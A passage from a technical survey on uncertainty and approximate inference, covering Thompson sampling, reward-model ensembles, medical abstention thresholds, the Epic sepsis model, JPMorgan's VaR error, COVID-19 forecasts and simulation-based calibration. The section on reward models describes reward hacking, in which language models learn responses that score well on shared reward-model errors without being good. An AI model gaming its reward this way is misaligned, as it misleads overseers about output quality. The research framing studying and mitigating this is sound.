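|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13% | 21% | 0.8% |
| Too wide (× 4.5) | 40% | 43% | 29% |
| Too narrow (× 0.3) | 0.008% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

With the wide posterior, the algorithm tries the better arm early but keeps returning to the worse one long after the data show which is better. With the narrow posterior, once the algorithm has learned that arm 2 averages 0.5, it tries arm 1 only about once in 260 rounds, so the mistaken prior belief about arm 1 persists. In 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds, both approximations led to more regret than exact sampling.

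Neither error is permanent in this example. The wide posterior still narrows as data arrive, and sampling from the narrow one will eventually lead to enough trials of arm 1 to learn its value. Phan and colleagues prove theorems about approximations that do not tend to recover in this way.

### When a small constant error causes linear regret

The theorems measure error with α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(posterior, q) is the case α = 1, and KL(q, posterior) is the limit as α goes to 0.

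The first theorem covers every α above 0. An approximation can stay within any fixed divergence of the posterior, however small, and still pick the worse of two arms with constant probability. The proof divides the probability that arm 1 is better by a number slightly above 1 and gives the remaining probability to arm 2. If KL(posterior, q) can be as large as 0.1, such an approximation can pick arm 2 in at least 9.5 per cent of rounds, even when the exact posterior probability that arm 1 is better is almost 1. If the arms' average rewards differ by 0.1, it loses at least 95 in reward over 10,000 rounds and 9,500 over a million. Regret is still linear if the system uses this approximation in a tenth of the rounds and picks the better arm in all the others.

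The second theorem covers every α below 1 and concerns approximations that explore too little. The approximation assigns zero probability to arm 1 being better, so the system always picks arm 2. The divergence KL(q, posterior) is −log P, where P is the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better. In the two-armed example, this divergence is 0.14 at the start and about 0.24 once the system knows arm 2's average. It then stays constant because rewards from arm 2 give no further information about arm 1. The theorem assumes a prior in which the value of arm 2 is independent of the difference between the arms.

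Forced exploration fixes this second failure. The system picks an arm at random with a probability that falls towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, such as 1/t in round t. This gives only about 14 random picks in a million rounds, but the picks never stop, so the exact posterior eventually settles on the best arm. If KL(q, posterior) stays bounded, the approximation must settle there too. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear for α ≤ 0, even if the bound is large.

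The theorem gives no time frame for this. If the bound is 2 and the exact posterior gives arm 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being better, the approximation can still pick arm 2 up to about 18 per cent of the time. If that chance is one in a trillion, the limit is about 8 per cent.

Forced random exploration doesn't help an approximation that already explores too much, because it doesn't lack data. In the simulations, forced exploration lowered regret for the narrow posterior but not for the wide one. It also helped factorised variational inference and a five-model ensemble on a problem with 50 arms. Exact sampling from the posteriors that these under-exploring methods had built up did about as badly as the approximations, so the harm came from the data they had collected.

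### Why approximate sampling can still work

These theorems describe the worst approximation that a given error allows, and Phan and colleagues say that low regret is still possible. Later work looked for conditions that rule out the worst cases.

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, study a method that computes a high percentile of the beliefs about each arm and picks the arm with the highest value. For rewards of 0 or 1, they show that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T times a power of log T, provided that the divergences between the approximate and exact beliefs stay below a constant in both directions for every arm. If only one direction is bounded, regret can still grow linearly.

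Bounding KL(posterior, q) keeps the approximation from greatly understating an arm's upper percentile. If the bound is 0.1, the approximation's 99th percentile is no lower than about the exact posterior's 92nd, so a good arm still gets tried. Bounding KL(q, posterior) only weakly limits how much the approximation can overstate the percentile. To compensate, the algorithm uses a less extreme percentile, which in round 10,000 is the 99th instead of the 99.99th.

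Their derivation relies on a tighter limit on the first kind of error, under which the approximation's 99th percentile could fall only to the exact posterior's 98.3rd. That limit fails when 8 per cent of the exact posterior, but only 1 per cent of the approximation, lies above some point. The approximation's 99th percentile is then the posterior's 92nd, even though KL(posterior, q) can be as low as 0.099. The √T rate therefore needs a new proof.

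The other condition is that the error shrinks as the posterior narrows. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) start each round's sampler from the previous round's sample. The posterior changes little between rounds, so a constant number of steps and a constant amount of data per round are enough to keep regret logarithmic in T, the best possible rate. Their proof requires *log-concave* distributions, a single-peaked family that includes the normal. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) extends guarantees for Langevin sampling to reinforcement learning under a broader condition, but notes that approximate samplers generally lack such guarantees. Neural network posteriors have many peaks, so designers who use them have experimental evidence but no comparable proof.

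### Penalties for uncertainty

A system can try to avoid the winner's curse by penalising options it is unsure about. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns which actions bring reward. When it has to learn from a fixed set of records, it often trains a model of the world on them and practises inside that model. Practice then rewards actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. A common remedy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to replace the predicted reward r with

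r − λu,

where u measures the model's uncertainty, usually by the disagreement within an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and action B has 1.5 and 0.4. With λ = 1 the system prefers B, by 1.1 to 0.9. With λ = 2 it prefers A, by 0.8 to 0.7. If the ensemble reported half of B's true uncertainty, the system would go back to B.

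The penalty weight λ is hard to carry over from one task to another because the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task (*UNIQ*, 2026). *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that ensemble variance mixes the model's lack of knowledge with randomness in the environment, so the penalty can also discourage actions whose outcomes are noisy but well understood.

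Disagreement can also miss important errors. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied ensembles that predict the movement of a block. Ten steps ahead, actions unlike the training data made the physical error 2.6 times as large (99 pixels against 38) but disagreement only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, disagreement was lower than for familiar actions, so a penalty based on it would have favoured the unfamiliar ones. In another test, something shoved the block unexpectedly. Disagreement flagged 6 per cent of these runs, while comparing the prediction with what happened flagged 85 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Disagreement was bound to fail this test because the shove was not yet in the models' input, which is often true of unexpected events.

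### Reward models that share their mistakes

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on learned rewards. They collect people's comparisons of responses, train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reward hacking* occurs when responses score well but aren't good, for example because they are repetitive or too long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making under misspecification.

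One defence is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining them are limits or approximations of one formula:

effective reward = −β × log( average over models of exp(−r/β) ),

where β sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point. Suppose two reward models score a response 1 and 3. A very large β gives the mean, 2, and a β near zero gives the worst score, 1. With β = 1 the result is 1.57. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean, which is the common uncertainty penalty, gives 1.5. If both models score the response 3, the formula gives 3 for every β, whether or not they are right.

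Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking. The ensembles worked better when their members had different random seeds from the start of pretraining, rather than only in the final stage of training. Some kinds of reward hacking survived in all the ensembles because every member made similar errors.

Recent theory explains how much an ensemble can help. If J members have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, then, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out,

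variance of the average's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table applies this to five reward models with σ = 1 that choose the best of 32 equally good responses.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Overstatement of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.99 |
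| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.07 |

As the errors become more alike, disagreement falls and the ensemble's real error rises. Adding members does not fix this. Arbuzov calculates that averaging twelve judges cuts random noise to 0.29 of one judge's, but if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that training with an ensemble that has a shared bias leads the language model towards the behaviour that the biased average rewards.

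Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds two points for length, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if longer answers really were two points better. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

They tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, whose answers anyone can check, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a small language model. Averaging the five models' scores picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the 120 test problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct candidate. Averaging did better than using single models and greatly reduced the overstatement. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, gave 10.8 per cent, which is too close to the plain average to count as an improvement. The test is narrow,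 since the small model solved only 3 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, but it gives no evidence that penalising disagreement adds much to averaging.

### Thresholds for handing over to a person

Many systems act when they are confident and otherwise abstain or refer the case to a person. A confidence threshold can only catch errors that the system is uncertain about. If a model gives a wrong answer with 95 per cent confidence and the threshold is 90 per cent, the system acts on the answer without warning anyone.

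Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, measured this with eight open-weight models that read images and text. The models judged whether 3,888 brain MRI slices showed a tumour or gross abnormality and stated their confidence. The slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among any model's accepted answers to 5 per cent or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. With a 10 per cent limit, one model's answers could be accepted for 24.4 per cent of the slices, and the other models' answers for at most 2.5 per cent. Another model, MedGemma-4B, stated an average confidence of 0.95 but missed more than half of the lesions.

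Confidence depended mostly on which answer a model gave and had little to do with whether the answer was right. Gemma-4-12B, the model that kept 24.4 per cent, had an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no" answers, the average was 0.905 whether they were right or wrong. Any increasing rescaling of the confidences would leave their order the same, so it would not change which slices a model could keep.

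Testing only on healthy volunteers would have hidden the problem. InternVL2.5-8B was right on 96 per cent of their slices, so it met the 5 per cent error limit without referring any, but it missed 58 per cent of the abnormal slices from patients. The task was hard because each model saw one slice at a time and the reference labels also counted changes caused by treatment. That can explain the low accuracy, but a useful confidence score should have been lower to reflect the difficulty.

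Classifiers trained on hospital data show a related failure. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from records and chest X-rays. They scored how well each model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their main model scored 0.739 on all patients, but its score fell to 0.705 on average when it set aside its most uncertain cases. This can happen when a condition is rare. If a model gives a patient who has the condition a 2 per cent probability, the entropy is only 0.10, so the system keeps the missed case, while it refers a correct 60 per cent prediction because the entropy is 0.67.

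Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the score with abstention to 0.764, but the model's overall calibration error also rose, from 2.1 to 4.9 per cent. A developer who looked only at overall calibration would therefore have rejected the model that scored better with abstention.

The approximate posterior also affects which referral rule works best. In the retinal-photograph tests by Toure and Stephens, the system referred the 20 per cent of images with the highest uncertainty. Among the remaining images, it classed 30 to 44 per cent of the serious cases as safe, depending on the rule. The best rule with variational inference had a risk score of 0.285, where lower is better. With Monte Carlo dropout, its score worsened to 0.419, while the rule that had come third improved from 0.416 to 0.197. A hospital that chose its rule with one approximation and switched to the other could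 lose most of the benefit.

Uncertainty scores often help identify errors. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a per-pixel error rate of 2.1 per cent in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4 per cent in the third with the highest. The chosen threshold caught 84.3 per cent of unreliable results, so about one in six still passed. For language models, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports that a self-questioning method with a confidence threshold of 0.90 cut wrong answers by 32 per cent while abstaining on 12.3 per cent of questions.

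Developers can set a threshold more safely by using real outcomes. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate among accepted answers on held-out cases, calculates an upper confidence bound, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If 10 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 3.3 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 5.6 per cent, so the threshold fails a 5 per cent target. The guarantee holds for new cases like the held-out ones. The method cannot make an uninformative score useful. With the MRI models, it would refer every patient's slice.

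A single threshold can also mix different reasons to abstain. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions the model would answer wrongly from questions that have no answer. For one 8-billion-parameter model, separate thresholds for the two kept 75 per cent of the correct answers while meeting both error limits, compared with 31 per cent for a single confidence threshold.

Even a correct referral can do harm, because it can affect the judgment of the person who receives it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. The error rate among accepted answers excludes these mistakes, so a fair test of a referral threshold must also count errors on referred cases.

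## Sepsis alerts, trading risk limits and epidemic forecasts

The Epic Sepsis Model, a trading-risk model at JPMorgan and the US COVID-19 case forecasts all informed real decisions, and all were much less reliable than their stated figures implied. Each estimated a current risk or a future number rather than the value of new data, so proxy error and update error apply to them in a looser sense. Here, proxy error comes from learning from past records that differ from the cases a system is used on, and update error comes from a flawed or simplified calculation that turns those records into a prediction.

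### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records cover about 41 per cent of the US inpatient market, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold.

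Epic fitted the model, a penalised logistic regression, to past records from a small number of hospitals. The model adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotic orders, and converts the total into a probability. Epic used the billing codes that hospitals enter to claim payment to mark which past patients had sepsis. These codes are a proxy label because they show that staff recorded sepsis at some point in a stay, but not when the illness began.

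Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and triggered alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and 159 other patients, so about one alert in eight would be correct.

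Timing explains part of the gap. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics for a suspected infection, a model that takes the order as an input can "predict" sepsis without telling the doctor anything new. For example, if clinicians have ordered antibiotics for 60 per cent of patients with sepsis and 10 per cent of the others, a rule that uses only the order has an AUC of 0.75, although it would be useless before the order. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Another study, described in TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*, found the model more accurate than older checklists at high thresholds, but it was slower and missed more cases.

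Epic responded in 2021 that the Michigan study did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. If tuning means changing the alert threshold, a lack of tuning cannot explain the low AUC, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records could raise the AUC.

The sepsis model also fell short of Epic's reported performance outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Only three tested the sepsis model, but they covered 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The pooled AUC was 0.65, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.61 to 0.70, and Epic's reported range lay entirely above that interval. Epic's figures were more accurate for its index for predicting sudden deterioration,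 which had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside tests, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own.

Results at individual hospitals also differ widely from the average. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12 per cent of admissions, and highest at two where sepsis made up 4 to 5 per cent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC across published tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

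In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It uses a different algorithm, which fits many small decision trees one after another, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had already retrained the new version.

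| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, three sites | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Patel and colleagues, 11 sites pooled | 1 | 0.65 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic, three sites | 2 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |

The new version was better at every site, and this time the external results agreed with the vendor's. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

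Most of the Epic model's alerts are still false. At a threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. If each 15-minute score is counted separately, staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that came within four hours of sepsis onset. The threshold that catches 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get very different results. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases.

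The label has improved but is still a proxy. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis from organ failure and orders for cultures and antibiotics, so patients whom nobody treated for sepsis count as not having it. An alert may also prompt the orders that later make it count as correct. The researchers found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small, but both versions were already prompting clinicians. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

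### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 95 per cent level is $66 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in twenty. VaR is a single point on the predictive distribution of losses, so it does not measure how large the losses beyond it will be.

Banks usually estimate value at risk (VaR) by applying past price changes to the positions they hold now, using the past as a proxy for tomorrow. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the 95 per cent VaR is 1.645σ, or about $132 million when σ is $80 million. Managers set limits on VaR, and a trading unit that exceeds its limit is supposed to reduce its risk or get permission to continue.

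JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value changes with investors' views of how likely companies are to default. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million.

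In January 2013, the bank's own task force reported that staff had run the new model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. One spreadsheet, which measured daily changes in certain rates, should have divided each change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct figure is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change and therefore the measured volatility.

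If the old figure was right and σ was $80 million, a VaR of $66 million would be only 0.82 standard deviations, and losses would exceed it on 21 per cent of days instead of 5. The spreadsheet error affected only some of the model's inputs, and the new model also used a different method, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

In April 2012, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the positions of a trader nicknamed the London Whale. On 10 May the bank disclosed heavy losses and said it had gone back to the old model. It restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concerns that the change of model had left investors without adequate information about the bank's risks.

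The loss of at least $6.2 billion in 2012 came from the positions, whose market value would have fallen by the same amount whatever the spreadsheet showed. The faulty model made it easier to keep and enlarge them, because its lower risk estimate brought the office back under its limit. Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio's face value roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

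The old model would not have predicted a loss of this size either. If each day's result is independent and the portfolio stays the same, a daily VaR of $132 million implies a 95 per cent VaR of about $2.1 billion over a year of 250 trading days. The real loss was three times that. Past prices were a poor proxy for a portfolio this large because they came from days when nobody was trying to sell that much, and the bank could not sell its holdings without moving the market against itself.

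The bank also had other warnings. The Senate report counts more than 330 breaches of the office's other risk limits in the first four months of 2012. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks in Big Trades*, a separate risk gauge projected in February that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) calls the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and concedes that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. Managers were already overriding several warnings, and a correct VaR would have been one more.

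### COVID-19 case forecasts

From August 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published weekly forecasts of how many COVID-19 cases each state would report over the next four weeks, with intervals around each forecast. The forecasts came from dozens of teams through the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Hub combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' values at each point in the distribution, such as the lower end of the 95 per cent interval.

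Forecasters used past trends as a proxy for the coming weeks. The Hub's simplest reference model, or baseline, predicted that cases would stay at last week's level, with an interval based on past week-to-week changes. Most teams used more elaborate models but still assumed that behaviour would not change. Of the 25 groups listed on the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) page for 25 November, 19 assumed that existing social distancing would continue for all four weeks. Five made assumptions about how distancing would change, and one combined both approaches.

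Taking the median at each point also left out some of the uncertainty. Suppose three teams give 95 per cent intervals of 90 to 110, 100 to 120 and 110 to 130. The median interval is 100 to 120, which is no wider than each team's own, even though the teams disagree. Averaging their normal distributions would give an interval of about 93 to 127.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from August 2020 to December 2021. Coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell below 50 per cent as cases grew in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave. In the last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the interval for most locations at every horizon.

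The intervals' coverage fell at longer horizons. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the Hub's leaders, found coverage of 89 to 92 per cent one week ahead for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Four weeks ahead, coverage was 88 per cent for deaths but below 80 per cent for cases. These averages do not show how the intervals performed during surges.

The baseline's success shows how much the narrow intervals mattered. Only seven of 22 teams beat it on state forecasts, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Its flat prediction was wrong whenever cases were rising or falling fast, but it outperformed most teams in those periods because its intervals were wider. The strongest team forecast, LNQ-ens1, covered at least 90 per cent of outcomes at every geographic scale, but it stopped in June 2021, before Delta, so it was not tested in the two later waves.

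Judging forecasts by their performance in surges can be unfair. A correct 95 per cent interval misses 5 per cent of the time, and the misses tend to fall in weeks of unusual change, so even a perfect forecaster looks bad if critics pick those weeks afterwards. States also surge together, so fifty misses in one week may reflect a single surprise. Reich and colleagues acknowledge both points, but they found low coverage over many consecutive weeks in several separate waves, which is hard to explain by bad luck. Coverage was also too low for nearly every outcome and horizon across the whole period, a result that doesn't depend on which weeks are chosen.

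The problem was exposed because the forecasters published their record. In November 2020 the CDC was already warning on its page that case counts were falling outside the intervals more often than expected. In September 2021 the Hub first cut its official case forecasts from four weeks ahead to two, then to one. Its informal rule was that published forecasts should never have coverage below 50 per cent for more than three weeks in a row.

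The CDC then withdrew even the short forecasts. In text dated 26 January, HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022) says this was because recent case forecasts had "shown low reliability", with too many reported cases outside the intervals at all four horizons. The CDC would keep collecting forecasts but would not summarise them "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". It also warned readers not to rely on the ensemble to predict rapid changes in hospital admissions or deaths. Lopez and colleagues say the CDC stopped posting in December 2021, while the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) says case forecasts stopped in February 2022. The two dates may refer to different steps.

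Forecasting cases was also hard because states reported them late, revised their counts and changed their definitions, and home tests often went unreported. Lopez and colleagues got nearly the same results after removing weeks with revised or abnormal counts, so data faults probably weren't the main cause. The lack of an early signal was a bigger difficulty. Deaths follow reported cases by weeks, so teams forecasting deaths could use case counts as a warning, but teams forecasting cases had nothing as reliable.

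Later work suggests that better intervals were possible. On US COVID-19 data, the method in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* produced intervals with coverage close to the stated levels, though slightly too low for the wider intervals. The test used only the case counts available on each forecast date. But the published coverage is averaged over all dates, states and horizons, which can hide failures during surges.

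### Which error dominated, and how far the cases can show it

Proxy error was probably the main problem in the sepsis and COVID-19 cases. The sepsis model was trained on billing codes and data from a few hospitals, and its accuracy varied greatly at other hospitals. The COVID-19 forecasts assumed that recent trends would continue, and they failed when the trends changed. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error is the clearest calculation mistake in the three cases, but the positions and the price history accounted for more of the gap between the estimated risk and the eventual loss.

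These are judgments about what is most plausible, because nobody changed one part of each system while keeping the rest the same. For its second version, Epic changed the algorithm, responded to criticisms of the original method and let hospitals retrain on their own records. The AUC rose, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better records and how much from a better algorithm. Separating the two would require training the old algorithm on the new records and the new algorithm on the old ones.

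JPMorgan's restatement comes closer to an experiment, because the bank applied two models to the same positions in the same quarter. The difference between $67 million and $129 million therefore comes entirely from the models. That difference still combines the spreadsheet error with the deliberate changes of method, and separating them would take a third run with only the division error corrected.

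The forecasts should be the easiest case to study, because the Hub's archive preserves every submission. But Lopez and colleagues could not tell which features made some models better, because teams described their methods only briefly and changed them over time. The LNQ-ens1 team chose the weights on its component models by hand each week, so rerunning such a system would not reproduce the original decisions.

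In all three cases, the estimates could also affect the outcomes used to judge them. Clinicians may respond to a sepsis alert by giving the treatment that defines the label, traders may take larger positions when estimated value at risk (VaR) is low, and people may stay at home because of a high epidemic forecast. If a forecast of 2 million cases leads to precautions and only 1.5 million occur, the records cannot show whether the forecast was wrong or the precautions worked.

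Selection bias is another problem. The Senate investigated the London Whale because the loss was enormous, and had no reason to investigate spreadsheets with similar errors at banks that made money. The three cases therefore show that such errors occur and can matter, but not how often.

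## Testing the update on simulated data

A simulation can isolate the update error, which nobody could do in the sepsis, trading and epidemic cases. If testers draw the data from the model itself, the proxy is the data-generating process, so the proxy error is zero. Any miscalibration then comes from the update, either from the approximation or from a mistake in the code.

The same design prevents these tests from detecting proxy error. As *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes, calibration tests work only on simulated observations. The sensor model with the wrong variance would pass them all, because its simulated readings would have the same wrong variance.

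### Simulation-based calibration

One simulated dataset proves little. The coin's exact posterior misses the truth if a fair coin happens to give nine heads in ten tosses, while a faulty program that ignored the tosses and returned the even prior would include it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the test many times:

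1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that value.
3. Run the approximate inference on the dataset and take L draws from the posterior it produces.
4. Count how many of the L draws lie below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

With exact inference, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely because, given the simulated data, the value that produced them is a random draw from the same posterior as the other L draws. With nine draws and 1,000 repetitions, each of the ten ranks should occur about 100 times, and with random variation most counts should fall between about 76 and 125.

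The shape of the histogram shows how the approximate posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws, so the lowest and highest ranks are too common and the histogram looks like a ∪. If they are too wide, the true value usually lands in the middle of the draws and the histogram looks like a ∩. A slope indicates bias, since draws that are too low on average push the ranks up. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, neighbouring draws resemble each other, which can produce spikes at both ends even when the sampler is correct, so Talts and colleagues thin the chain, keeping only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

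The earlier example with two correlated parameters shows how informative the test can be. Each parameter has an exact variance of 1, but the factorised fit gives 0.19. Its nominal 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √0.19, or 0.85, on each side of the centre, and a normal variable with variance 1 falls within it 61 per cent of the time. The lowest and highest tenths of the ranks would each contain 29 per cent of the cases. The table also includes the other fit from that example, which minimises the reverse divergence and gives each parameter its correct variance of 1.

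| Quantity | Coverage, fitted variances 0.19 | Histogram | Coverage, fitted variances 1 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either parameter | 61% | ∪ | 95% | Flat |
| Sum | 46% | ∪ | 84% | ∪ |
| Difference | 99% | ∩ | Nearly 100% | ∩ |

The simulations also show how large the update error is. Averaged over simulated datasets, the exact posterior variance equals the squared distance between the true value and the exact posterior mean. The factorised fit has the correct mean here, so a tester can calculate the update error without computing the exact posterior. The average squared error for the sum is 3.8 and the fit's variance is 0.38, so the update error is 3.42. If the fitted mean were also wrong, the squared error would be larger and this calculation would overstate the update error.

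Testers can use the same simulations to correct a fit. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) divide the difference between each true value and the fitted mean by the fitted standard deviation, then multiply the posterior's width by the standard deviation of the results. They tried this on a normal model whose posterior they had deliberately made three times too narrow, so that its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value only 49 per cent of the time. The method gave a factor of 3.08, which raised coverage to 95.1 per cent. Each quantity needs its own factor. For the correlated pair, the factors would be 2.3 for each parameter, 3.2 for the sum and 0.73 for the difference.

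A weaker version of the test checks only whether the fit is centred correctly. Yao and colleagues check whether the histogram is symmetric, which suits variational methods because they often locate a parameter well but understate its uncertainty. The factorised fit would pass, because its ∪-shaped histogram is symmetric.

### Expected coverage in simulation-based inference

Physicists, epidemiologists and neuroscientists often have a program that simulates a phenomenon but no formula for the likelihood of a given result. *Simulation-based inference* approximates the posterior from many simulated pairs of parameters and results, often by training a neural network on them. Testing the inference on simulated data is natural because the simulator already exists.

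The *expected coverage* test takes the smallest region that holds, say, 95 per cent of the approximate posterior and counts how often that region contains the true parameters. It uses all the parameters together, so it can detect a missing correlation that the separate histograms don't show. For the fit with variances of 1, the 50 per cent region would contain the true pair about 59 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent region about 92 per cent.

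Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, ran this test on seven problems, including a queue, a predator and its prey, an epidemic spreading over a grid, and the masses of colliding black holes. They compared seven methods. Two were *amortised*, meaning that one trained network handles any dataset, and the other five started again for each dataset. Training budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

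Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with small budgets and with the methods that start afresh, although those methods are designed for small budgets. A large budget did not guarantee adequate coverage. Some methods work in rounds, using each approximate posterior to decide which parameters to simulate next. Hermans and colleagues suggest that these methods can become overconfident when an early round wrongly excludes some values, because later rounds never simulate those values and cannot correct the mistake. Narrow posteriors cause the same problem in Thompson sampling.

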